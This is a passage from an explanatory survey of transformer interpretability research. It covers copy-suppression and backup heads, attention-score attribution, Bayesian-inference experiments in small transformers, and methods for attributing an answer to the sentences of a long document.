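- **Query–key:** they used the vector that stands for a predicted token as the query and the early-layer vectors of all tokens as keys. For 95.7% of tokens, the best match was the token itself. The match was much weaker when the query was also an early-layer vector, so the head isn't simply looking for identical words.

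Finally, they removed everything the head does except lowering the scores of tokens it attended to. They kept this effect only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model ranked as most likely to come next. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

Head 10.7 therefore attends to "Mary" largely because the model is already about to predict it, and the head then makes that prediction less likely. A reader who took the weight as evidence for "Mary" would get both the order of events and the direction of the effect wrong.

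McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces such heads. The heads may prevent overconfidence, since removing the direct effect of head 10.7 turns the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. But the researchers point out that this could also be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

### Heads that take over

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads made up for the loss. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads backup name movers, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight have attention patterns like those of the name movers. The other four are more varied, and one mostly attends to "John" and copies it.

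In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 from 2.57. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate removals. To confirm that the backups cause the recovery, they removed the name movers and then held the heads their method had picked out at their normal outputs, and the logit difference dropped sharply.

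A backup head that does nothing in the intact model looks the same as an irrelevant head. Gong and colleagues therefore measured the damage from removing each head, before and after removing the name movers, and ranked heads by the increase. A known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. The figure was about 40% when they instead removed other sets of three heads, with similar damage, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

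Compensation also occurs in other tasks. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers knock out one attention layer during factual recall, another layer increases its effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured compensation in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training data. The model partly compensated for the loss of many heads in later layers, including heads in the last layer, which have no attention or feed-forward layer after them. The final normalisation can help there by rescaling what remains.

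In GPT-2, McDougall and colleagues found two ways in which heads compensate when the name movers stop copying a name. The negative heads suppress the name less, which accounts for 39% of the recovery, and the backup heads pay more attention to it. Wang and colleagues had suggested that models learn to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. But McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout.

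Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on when a component is removed. They varied the strength λ of a component's signal, where 1 is normal, 0 means that the signal is missing and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer and fitted a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

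If γ is negative, the later component always counteracts the signal. For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5, the component contributes −1 when the signal is normal and 0.5 when it is missing. Anyone who compared only these two cases would think the component had started compensating for the missing signal, although it followed the same rule in both.

In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 later components had a clear slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted results at intermediate strengths fairly well, although Ahmad and colleagues note that another smooth curve might too. On the name task, seven of the ten GPT-2 heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

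This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' dormant backups. A component with own = 1 and γ = −1 would look dormant, because it contributes 0 while the signal is normal and 1 when it is missing. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) also reports a gradual response when ten heads of Pythia-410M were removed one at a time. The backup heads contributed more, and copy suppression faded until it had almost vanished at the tenth removal. Cutting only the direct connections from those ten heads to the backup heads did not produce the same response as removing the ten heads completely, so the backups must respond partly to something that reaches them by another route.

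### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Path patching identified the heads that steer the name movers' attention, but it took further experiments to work out what their signal contained. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, read this from the attention score directly. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as the sum of a few features from a large collection, plus an error for whatever the features miss. Suppose the vector at the querying position contains features with directions uₐ and strengths fₐ, and the vector at the other position contains features with directions v_b and strengths g_b. The attention score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two vectors, so it splits into one term for each pair of features:

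sᵢⱼ = (1/√dₖ) Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (uₐᵀ W_QK v_b) + terms with biases and errors

This method is called QK attribution. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs of features increased the head's attention to a position and which reduced it.

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 in what year World War II ended and offered the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Their older method, which froze the attention weights, showed only that the model answered "B" because information about "B" came from the "B" option. QK attribution shows why the attention heads attended to that option. According to Luger and colleagues, the main interaction is between a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question and a key feature for "correct answer". The query's constant bias also interacts with "correct answer", so these heads have a constant tendency to attend to correct answers,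 which is stronger when the question has options.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues weakened the "correct answer" features in the keys on option B. In two further experiments, they also added these features to the keys on option A or option C. The model's answer changed with these edits, and they consider the mechanism confirmed.

A mechanism confirmed on one question may not be the only one. *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* points out that when the options come before the question, the model can't mark the right option at its own position, because the causal mask keeps that position from attending to the question. Yet Llama 3 models seem to use similar heads in both orders. This comparison lists only the heads that affect the answer directly, so it could miss differences earlier in the model. It also concerns different models from those Kamath and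 colleagues studied, and their example put the question first. Still, the result makes it unlikely that "correct answer" features fully explain how models handle multiple-choice questions.

The "correct answer" features don't always decide the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes preliminary work on questions that Haiku often gets wrong. On these questions, the features are usually still strongest on the right option, but other pairs of features lower that option's score.

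### Attention as a comparison

In another example, Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered yes, and when they changed "yellow" to "red", it answered no. They had expected the model to work out the colour of a banana first and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

The heads compare the colour with the noun through their attention scores. From the position of the colour word, one set of heads attends to "banana" if the colour fits, and another set attends to it if the colour doesn't. In the first set, pairing the banana feature with the yellow feature raises the score, and pairing it with the red feature lowers it; the second set has the opposite signs. The value–output side of the first set then turns general information about the noun into a feature for plausible properties,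 while that of the second set turns it into a feature for statements that don't fit.

Kamath and colleagues tested this by weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one in only these heads' queries. The first set of heads stopped attending to "banana", the second set started, and the answer changed from yes to no. Scaling up the output of a single head could also flip the answer. Changing a no to a yes took larger edits than the reverse. The researchers suggest that several heads may each check one aspect of a statement, and that the model answers yes only if every aspect matches, so one clear mismatch is enough to produce a no.

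The same heads distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". A feature for numbers that are five apart matches the 5 but not the 6, and again the model doesn't seem to calculate the sum first.

A heat map would highlight "banana" for both colours, but in different heads. "Banana" also supplies much the same information in both cases. Whether the answer is yes or no depends on how much weight each set of heads gives "banana", so a method that holds the attention weights fixed would miss this comparison.

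### What the scores leave out

QK attribution explains a score, but the weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, including those that lower a score, but they must search by hand for the competing positions that matter. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues were still studying one pair of tokens at a time. They note that this would hide a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, and otherwise to B", which a head can follow by giving A a higher score than B.

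Error terms also hide some of the computation. In the World War II example, Kamath and colleagues traced the "correct answer" features to features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but they couldn't work out how the model combines the two because error terms concealed what came from other tokens.

Interventions on attention heads are harder to interpret when other heads compensate for the change. When Haiku completes "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text, heads attend to "Sally" partly because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. To stop the model from repeating the name, Kamath and colleagues had to remove this feature from the keys in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that other heads begin to attend to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't editing, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the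 same effect.

An explanation of single examples may also fail to generalize. The head that links the "1" and "776" of 1776 does so through features for those two tokens, which suggests that it would handle any year from 1000 to 1999. Luger and colleagues tried all of these years and found that it attends strongly only up to 1986, a limit that neither the heat maps nor the attributions had shown.

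### One task, several circuits

Wang and colleagues averaged their results over many sentences, so their circuit could combine different ways of solving the same task. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace a separate circuit for each prompt. They use singular value decomposition to split W_QK into pairs of directions, one for the query and one for the key. Each pair adds a term to the attention score. They then calculate how much every earlier component writes along each direction and remove the most important contributions until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the signals that made the head attend to that position. They recompute the softmax after each removal, so this method does account for competition between positions.

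*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) also splits attention scores into a few readable parts without starting from an autoencoder's features. After splitting the scores, Franco and colleagues' method repeats the analysis for each component it finds until it reaches the input.

In GPT-2, the circuits for the name task fall into two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name comes first or second, and the wording of the sentence makes little difference. In Pythia-160M, the circuits differ mainly by wording. So a circuit found in one model is a poor guide to which prompt changes will matter in another.

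The name mover 9.9 appears in both of GPT-2's groups but receives very different signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head, 8.6, writes the same feature at the final "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. This doesn't work when the right name comes first, as "Mary" does in Wang and colleagues' example, where 9.9 relies on more general signs of parallel structure. The heat map would show 9.9 attending to the right name in both cases.

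A language model wrote these descriptions after looking at texts in which each signal is strong, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. By their test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 have a description that fits better than chance, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma-2 2B. The researchers don't trace what leads a feed-forward block to produce a signal, so their circuits also have gaps.

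They repeated the experiment with mGPT, a multilingual model, in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The circuits for all four languages shared many components. They again differed most by the order of the names, but within each order they also differed by language. Circuits differed more between more distantly related languages, with a correlation of 0.88, although four languages give only six pairs.

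## Small transformers that perform Bayesian inference

Some researchers train small transformers on artificial sequences that they generate from known probabilities. This lets them calculate exactly how much each token should change a prediction, which nobody can do for ordinary text. They then check whether the model's predictions and attention weights agree with the calculation.

### Evidence as a change in log-odds

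Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and tosses it several times. Coin H shows A on 80% of tosses and B on the rest, and coin H′ does the reverse. Bayes' rule gives the log-odds of H after n tosses:

log [P(H | x₁…xₙ) / P(H′ | x₁…xₙ)] = log [P(H) / P(H′)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | H) / P(xᵢ | H′)]

The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any toss, which is 0 here. Each toss then adds a term for the evidence it provides. An A adds log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, and a B subtracts the same amount. In Chedid's example, the sequence AAB gives a total of 1.39, so the probability of H is 80%. The chance that the next toss shows A is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%.

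The terms add up in this way only if the tosses are independent once one knows which coin it is.

### When attention weights are posterior probabilities

A head's weights are positive and sum to 1, like the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Gabbur, Bilkhu and Movellan (2021), in *Probabilistic Attention for Interactive Segmentation*, worked out a model in which they are exactly that. The hypotheses concern which position is the source of the query. The model first picks a position j with prior probability πⱼ. It then draws the query q from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on that position's key kⱼ, with variance σ² in each component. Once the query is known, Bayes' rule gives

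P(j | q) ∝ πⱼ exp(−‖q − kⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The squared distance equals ‖q‖² − 2q · kⱼ + ‖kⱼ‖². Its first term is the same for every position, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1:

P(j | q) ∝ πⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / σ²) exp(−‖kⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

Two choices turn this into softmax attention. Setting σ² to √dₖ makes q · kⱼ / σ² the ordinary attention score. Choosing a prior that grows with the length of the key, πⱼ ∝ exp(‖kⱼ‖² / 2√dₖ), cancels the last factor and leaves the attention weight αⱼ. If all keys have the same length, this prior is uniform.

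The head's output can also be interpreted as an expected value. If each source j supplies a vector with mean vⱼ, the expected vector given the query is Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ, which is what the head computes. Chedid, who restated the derivation in November 2026, stresses that this posterior mean has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate. Gabbur and colleagues had derived the same sum as the most probable value, in the limit where the distribution of values becomes infinitely broad.

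A model designed to help people outline objects in images applies Bayesian updating by shifting its keys towards the queries it receives. This raised the overlap between its outline and the correct one by about 10 percentage points before the user had made any correction.

### What the derivation assumes

One can choose the required prior for any set of keys, so the derivation applies to every softmax head, including one with random, untrained matrices. It therefore can't show that a model has learned to weigh evidence.

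The prior is also strange because it favors positions with longer keys. With 64 components per key, a position whose key has length 10 is 9.5 times as probable a source as one whose key has length 8, before the query is taken into account. A model could learn to use key length this way, but the derivation gives no reason to expect that it would.

The Gaussian assumption also looks doubtful because it conflicts with the usual argument for dividing scores by √dₖ. That argument assumes that the components of queries and keys have variance 1, which makes both vectors about 8 long, but a query drawn from a Gaussian with variance 8 around such a key would be about 24 long. Training can change these lengths, so testing the Gaussian assumption would require measuring them in real heads.

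Attention sinks are another problem for reading attention weights as probabilities. The first token often gets a large weight, which would make it the most likely source of information, although it contributes little to the output.

Even if all the assumptions held, the probabilities would be about sources, not about the world. In Chedid's example sentence, "The scientist placed the sample in the refrigerator because it needed cooling," a weight of 0.9 from "it" to "sample" could mean there is a 90% probability that "it" refers to the sample, but not that the sample is 90% likely to have needed cooling.

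A probable source may also matter little to the prediction. In one of Chedid's examples, a hypothesis with a probability of 95% predicts some next token with a probability of 0.70, and its rival predicts it with 0.69, so shifting belief between them hardly changes the token's predicted probability. In another, the 95% hypothesis gives a token zero probability and the 5% hypothesis gives it 0.8, so the token's entire 4% chance comes from the unlikely hypothesis.

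### Averaging against adding

In this model, exactly one position produced the query, so the probabilities of the possible sources sum to 1. But several clues about the world can be right at once. If two witnesses independently agree, we should be more confident than if we had heard only one, and a head that averages their evidence doesn't reproduce this increase in confidence.

The table compares the two calculations for independent clues that are each 80% reliable, starting from even odds.

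| Clues | Sum of log-odds | Probability from the sum | Average log-odds | Probability from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for | 1.39 | 80% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 for | 2.77 | 94% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 3 for | 4.16 | 98% | 1.39 | 80% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 1.39 | 80% | 0.46 | 61% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |

The average has the right direction but doesn't reflect the number of clues. Multiplying it by that number would recover the sum, but an attention head can't do this through its weights, because softmax makes them add up to 1. Another part of the model has to supply the number of clues.

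If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the right answer is 80%, and adding the two statements to get 94% is overconfident. Text often contains such repetition, so a language model that added up every statement it read would often be too sure.

### A common cause with two effects

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) trained models on this problem in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*. Their sequences consist of groups of three symbols, which represent a cause and two effects. The cause is plus or minus with equal probability, and each effect independently has the same sign as the cause with probability p. The symbols appear in random order, so a model sometimes sees both effects first and has to predict the cause.

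The paper uses three such systems, which it calls contexts, with p equal to 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Each has six symbols of its own, one for each sign of each variable. One effect provides evidence λ = log[p/(1 − p)], so the correct log-odds that the cause is plus are λ after one plus, 2λ after two pluses, and 0 after a plus and a minus. For p = 0.8, two agreeing effects should give the 94% in the table.

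Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 tiny transformers, each with two layers, one attention head per layer, vectors of 16 components and 4,051 parameters. They held out one of three contexts for each model, with 15 models per held-out context. In that context, the model was never trained to predict the cause from both effects, because whenever the cause came last, they removed it from the training objective and blocked attention to it. To predict it correctly, the model would have to apply a method it learned in the other two contexts.

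Mohammadpour and Franke replaced a layer's attention output with its output on another sequence and found that only one of the two attention layers mattered, the first in 31 models and the second in 14. In that layer, the attention weights depended only on position, so the head gave an effect the same weight whether it was plus or minus, and whether it came from the most reliable context or the least.

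The evidence is in the token vectors. The vectors for the plus and minus versions of an effect are further apart in contexts where effects are more reliable. Attention then roughly averages these vectors. After two tokens, each one contributes 0.54 to 0.57 times as much as it would alone, compared with 0.5 for an exact average and 1 for a sum.

As a result, the part of the vector that represents belief about the cause typically has one of three values after attention: one positive, one negative, or zero. A second effect that agrees with the first leaves the value unchanged, and one that disagrees returns it to zero. The model therefore no longer represents the count at this stage, as the table suggests.

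### How the final normalisation restores the count

The last layer normalisation recovers the count by dividing the vector by a measure of its length. The vector is shorter after two agreeing effects than after one, so the division makes the belief larger.

The vector shrinks because of how the model represents which variables have already appeared. The directions for the cause and the two effects sum to roughly zero, so the average of any two is about minus half of the third. This average points away from the variable that is still to come, which indicates what kind of symbol to predict, and it is about half as long as the direction for a single variable.

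As a simplified example, suppose this identity part has length 4 after one effect and length 2 after two effects, while the belief part, which is perpendicular to it, stays at length 1.

| Effects seen | Identity part | Belief part | Total length | Belief after dividing by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4.12 | 0.24 |
| 2 that agree | 2 | 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |

The belief grows by a factor of 1.84. If one effect gave log-odds of 1.39, two that agreed would give 2.56. This is a probability of 93%, close to the correct 94%. If the effects disagreed, the belief part would be zero and stay zero. In the trained models, the normalisation accounted for most of the growth in log-odds, and the shrinking identity part accounted for most of the normalisation's effect.

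The method carried over to the held-out context, which the models had never practised, but its calibration only partly did. The models handled one effect correctly, but two agreeing effects gave log-odds below 2λ. The vectors shrank only 67% as much there as elsewhere, measured by squared length. In the simplified example, that would reduce the factor from 1.84 to 1.38 and the probability from 93% to 87%. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between the outputs of different components.

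### Changing the model's belief

A direction can look like a belief without the model using it as one, so Mohammadpour and Franke shifted the vector by different amounts along that direction, right after the relevant attention layer, and measured two predictions at once.

If the model has seen one effect, its belief about the cause should also determine what it expects of the other effect. Bayes' rule requires

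P(other effect is plus) − ½ = (2p − 1) × [P(cause is plus) − ½]

If p = 0.8 and the cause has an 80% probability of being plus, the other effect should have a 68% probability of being plus. The model's two predictions followed this relation across the whole range of changes, most closely in the context with the most reliable effects. The same change also shifted the cause's log-odds more after two effects than after one, by about the factor expected from the normalisation.

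This is much stronger evidence than a correlation between a vector and a probability, because changing one quantity moved two predictions by the right amounts. But the task has only one or two clues to count, so the result doesn't show that this mechanism could count as many as ten.

The attention weights in these models carry no information about the evidence. A heat map of the weights would look the same for two strong clues that agree as for two weak clues that cancel out, even though the model's predictions differ. One reason may be that the relevant tokens are always the ones since the last separator, so a fixed attention pattern is enough.

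### Eliminating possible answers

In other tasks, the attention pattern does change as evidence comes in. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, trained a transformer with 2.67 million parameters on one-to-one pairings of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. Each sequence reveals a new pairing one pair at a time, and the model has to predict the output for each new input. Outputs that have already appeared are impossible, and the rest are equally likely. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and training covered only 100,000, so the model couldn't succeed by memorising them.

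The correct uncertainty falls from 4.32 bits (log₂ 20) for the first pair to 1 bit for the nineteenth, when two outputs are left. On average, the model's uncertainty differed from the correct value by 0.003 bits. A network of similar size without attention was off by 1.85 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely queries and keys pointed in the same direction. A query matched many keys slightly in the first layer, but matched a few keys strongly by the sixth and last layer. They interpret this as attention narrowing to the answers that are still possible.

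The narrowing is clear, but it does not show that an attention weight equals the probability of an answer. Showing that would require comparing the two directly. A head can attend only to tokens already in the sequence, and the answers still possible are exactly those that have not appeared as outputs, so some of them may be missing from the sequence. The measurement also leaves out the lengths of the vectors, which affect the weights.

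This task also avoids the difficulty with averaging. One appearance is enough to rule out an output, so the model only has to detect whether each output has appeared. It can then give all remaining outputs the same score, and the final softmax divides the probability evenly among them.

Attention doesn't seem to perform most of the numerical computation here either. Late in training, the predictions kept getting more accurate while the attention patterns barely changed. Agarwal and colleagues also tested how well they could read the correct uncertainty from the residual stream before and after each block. They report that the feed-forward blocks improved this readout most, although their caption contradicts itself about which sign means an improvement.

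### Tracking a state that changes

In a second task, the hidden state changes from step to step, so old evidence gradually becomes less useful. Each sequence starts with the probabilities of these changes, followed by one symbol per step. Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences of 20 steps and tested it on longer ones, with and without attention in its top two layers. The table shows the average error in the model's uncertainty, in bits.

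| Steps | Full model | No attention in the top two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

Late attention hardly matters at the training length of 20 steps but is essential at longer lengths. An ablation test run only at 20 steps would have suggested that the model could do without it.

Attention weights aren't necessary for this kind of inference. Among models of similar size, Mamba, a state space model with no softmax weights, had an error of 0.024 bits on this task, compared with 0.049 for the transformer. The transformer was better at looking up one of 16 stored pairs from a cue, with an accuracy of 100% compared with Mamba's 97.8%, and it needed less training. Attention's particular strength therefore seems to be finding the right token rather than updating a belief.

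### Induction heads that count

Markov chains are sequences in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the last token or the last few. Predicting them combines the two tasks above, because a model has to find the relevant earlier tokens and count them.

Elhage and colleagues described a type of attention head called an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. This takes two layers. In the first, a head attends to the previous token, so that each position also records the token before it. In the second, the induction head attends to positions where that recorded token matches the current one, and copies the tokens at those positions.

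Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on chains with two or three possible tokens, and drew new probabilities at random for every sequence. In such a chain, the best prediction adds one to each count:

P(next is m) = (number of times m followed the current token + 1) / (number of earlier matches + number of possible tokens)

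The models first gave every token equal probability, then based their predictions on how often each token appeared in the sequence, and then switched abruptly to using which tokens had followed the current one. The final models' predictions were close to the best possible. Their attention heads average over all earlier occurrences of the current token and so collect statistics on what follows it, whereas a simple copying head would repeat what followed one occurrence.

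In the sequence b a b c b a c b, the last token, b, has occurred three times before, followed by a, c and a. A head that spreads its weight evenly over those three followers gets 67% for a, 33% for c and nothing for b. It would get the same result from 20 a's and 10 c's, because averaging again discards the number of matches. But the best predictions for a, c and b are 50%, 33% and 17% with 3 matches, and 64%, 33% and 3% with 30.

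### Reading the count from the start token

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, showed that a start token can solve this problem. Suppose that the start token has a fixed attention score and a value that favours all possible tokens equally. With three possible tokens, it can count as much as three matches. The head's weights then produce the best prediction directly:

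| Earlier matches | Weight on start token | Weight on each match | Prediction for a | Prediction for c | Prediction for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 a's, 1 c | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 20 a's, 10 c's | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

The start token stands for the prior, and its weight falls as matches accumulate. A weight of w implies 3(1 − w)/w matches, so a weight of 0.50 means 3 matches and a weight of 1/11 means 30. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, suggest that later parts of a model could recover the number of matches in the same way and use it to adjust the prediction. They offer this as a hypothesis because they measured predictions and didn't examine attention.

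D'Angelo and colleagues trained transformers on chains with five possible tokens, in which each token depends on the previous two. When the next-token probabilities after different pairs were unrelated, the trained induction head attended to exact matches and the start token, as predicted. However, the researchers had fixed the start token's embedding to a neutral vector, so the models didn't have to learn that themselves.

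Without a start token, the models gave some weight to partial matches, in which only one of the two tokens agreed. In the paper's construction, each token that agrees multiplies the weight by e^β. If β is 2, a full match receives 55 times as much weight as no match, and a partial match 7.4 times as much. Giving weight to partial matches keeps the model from relying too heavily on a few exact ones.

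Partial matches can also be real evidence. In a second version of the task, pairs with the same last token tended to have similar continuations. In this version, the trained models used partial matches even when they had a start token, and they gave more weight to matches on the last token than to matches on only the token before it.

These heads' weights come closer to measuring evidence than those of any other heads in this section. The total weight on positions that hold "a" is the head's support for "a", and the relative size of two weights shows how much one earlier observation counts compared with another. But a single weight can't be interpreted by itself, because the weights must sum to 1 while the evidence they represent has no upper limit. In the table, the weight on each match falls from 0.17 to 0.03, although each match is the same kind of observation in both cases.

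### Evidence from tokens that don't match

When the current token appears for the first time, an induction head has no earlier continuations to count, but what followed other tokens may still help predict the next one. Feder and Urbanke tested this with two kinds of chains, each with 64 possible tokens. In one kind, some tokens were common no matter which token came before, so any part of the sequence helped with prediction. In the other, different tokens had no such shared preference for what came next.

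The researchers compared trained transformers with a Bayesian predictor that knows the process that generates the sequences but not the probabilities in the current one. When a token appeared for the first time after 64 tokens in the first kind of chain, the Bayesian predictor did 0.799 bits better than assuming that all continuations were equally likely, and the transformer did 0.793 bits better. In the second kind, where it was impossible to improve on that assumption, the transformer gave all continuations almost equal probabilities, so it had learned when tokens that looked unrelated were informative.

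Such evidence can take more layers to use. In another experiment, each of 16 symbols stood for a hidden pair of properties, and the assignment changed with every sequence. A model can infer which symbols share a property from what follows each one, but it has to collect those statistics before it can compare them. The table shows the extra loss after 1,024 tokens compared with a predictor that knows all the probabilities.

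| Predictor | Extra loss (bits per token) |
|---|---|
| Two-layer transformers, two training runs | 0.143 and 0.134 |
| Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs | 0.124 |
| Eight-layer transformers, two training runs | 0.040 and 0.040 |
| Bayesian predictor that knows there are pairs | 0.038 |

The eight-layer models also trained on four times as many sequences, which accounts for part of the gain, but the two-layer models improved only a little with the same amount of training. Feder and Urbanke suggest that some layers collect statistics about each symbol and later layers compare them. If so, no single layer's weights would show how much a given token counted as evidence.

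### What does not carry over to large models

"Bayesian" in these experiments means correct for the kind of sequence the model trained on. Feder and Urbanke demonstrated this with a transformer that had learned a fixed table for splitting each of 64 tokens into two properties. They then scrambled the labels. In the harder version of the test, the transformer's extra loss after 1,024 tokens was still 2.309 bits per token, almost the same as the 2.299 bits of a Bayesian predictor with the same false assumption. More evidence didn't help because both predictors kept interpreting it with the original table.

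A large language model's training text doesn't come from a stable family of sources with known probabilities, so there is no exact posterior to compare its predictions with. Feder and Urbanke expect predictions to differ from Bayesian ones in such cases, and they cite work by Falck, Wang and Holmes, which found that language models violate a condition that Bayesian predictors must meet.

The mechanisms may not carry over to large models either. In Mohammadpour and Franke's models, the final normalisation can act as a counter because the vector holds little besides the variables of one small problem. A large model's vector holds information about many things, and the normalisation rescales all of it together. If two clues about one question shortened the vector, the model's confidence about unrelated questions would rise as well. Mohammadpour and Franke say that their results don't transfer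 directly to large models.

Reading a count from the start token is just as risky. The formula works if the start token has a neutral value and a fixed score, and if the head only matches earlier tokens. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value isn't neutral, since it tends to point away from other tokens' values. Induction heads can also have other uses. In GPT-2's circuit for completing names, they pass on where a name occurred before, a task that a count of the name's continuations wouldn't help with.

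Agarwal and colleagues call their experiments a lower bound for reasoning in large models, because the experiments show what transformers can do when the right answer is known. They suggest looking for the same patterns in the largest models, such as queries that match fewer keys in later layers. Finding these patterns would not show whether the attention weights are the right size. The researchers could check this in the small experiments only because they had generated the data themselves.

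## Finding which passage an answer relied on

Someone who asks a language model about a long document may want to know which sentences the answer came from. Researchers can't calculate how much each token in an ordinary document should matter, as they could for the artificial sequences in the previous section, so they usually remove a sentence and measure how much the probability of the model's answer falls.

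Influence in this sense differs from support. A sentence may prove an answer that the model would have given from memory anyway, so removing it changes almost nothing. Other words influence an answer without being evidence for it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, scored each token of a prompt by

log [P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt without the token)]

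where the probability without the token is an average over every token that could stand in its place, weighted by how well it fits the rest of the prompt. When the prompt consisted of a sentence and a question about it, the labels "Sentence" and "Question" scored high in most of the models, although neither label is evidence for anything.

### Scoring a method by removing sentences

An attribution method scores every sentence by its influence on the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) evaluates such methods in two ways. Both measure the probability of the original answer instead of having the model write a new one.

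The top-k drop tests whether a method finds the most important sentences:

log P(answer | document) − log P(answer | document without the k highest-scoring sentences)

If removing the top sentence lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.1, the top-1 drop is log 8, or 2.08. If the method picks an irrelevant sentence and removing it lowers the probability only to 0.76, the drop is 0.05.

The linear datamodeling score tests all of a method's sentence scores together. Researchers remove random sets of sentences and, for each set, add up the scores of the sentences that remain. They then calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities the model gives the answer after each removal.

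| Sentences kept | Sum of scores | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 6 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.10 |
| C | 1 | 0.05 |

The sums put the four cases in the right order except that the first two are swapped, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Neither measure depends on the scale of the scores.

### ContextCite

*ContextCite* (2024) learns these scores separately for each answer. It removes each sentence with probability one half, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this many times. It then fits a linear formula whose coefficients are the scores, one per sentence. The fit pushes most scores to zero, because an answer usually relies on only a few sentences. This lets the method work with fewer runs than there are sentences.

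Random removals can detect evidence that removing one sentence at a time would miss. In the following invented example, the model gives the answer a probability of 0.8 when it has enough evidence and 0.1 when it doesn't.

| | Either sentence is enough | Both sentences are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both kept | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Only one kept | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Neither kept | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Score of each from removing it alone | 0 | 0.7 |
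| Score of each from a linear fit | 0.35 | 0.35 |

If two sentences in the document contain the same information, removing only one has no effect, so both score zero. The linear fit gives each of them 0.35, since random removals sometimes take out both. But it gives the same scores when the answer needs both sentences, so the scores don't show whether the answer needs both or just one.

Adding up separate effects still gives a good approximation in practice. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 between ContextCite's predictions and the actual probabilities for Llama 3 8B on two question-answering datasets.

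The main drawback is that each answer takes at least 32 extra runs of the model. A better way of choosing what to remove may help. In one test in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), with the same number of model calls for each method, the paper's method had a top-3 drop of 0.917, compared with 0.802 for ContextCite and 0.107 for random choices.

### Why plain averaging does poorly

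The attention weights from the run that produced the answer require almost no extra computation by comparison. The simplest way to use them is to average the weight on each sentence over all heads and layers. In ContextCite's tests, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues recount, this worked nearly as well as ablation for some models and very poorly for others.

Averaging counts every head equally, although many heads follow grammar, attend to the previous token or put most of their weight on a sink. Suppose 2 heads out of 100 collect the facts for an answer, and they give the right sentence a weight of 0.60 and a wrong one 0.05. The other 98 give the right sentence 0.05 and the wrong one 0.08, perhaps because it is longer. The wrong sentence then has the higher average, 0.079 against 0.061.

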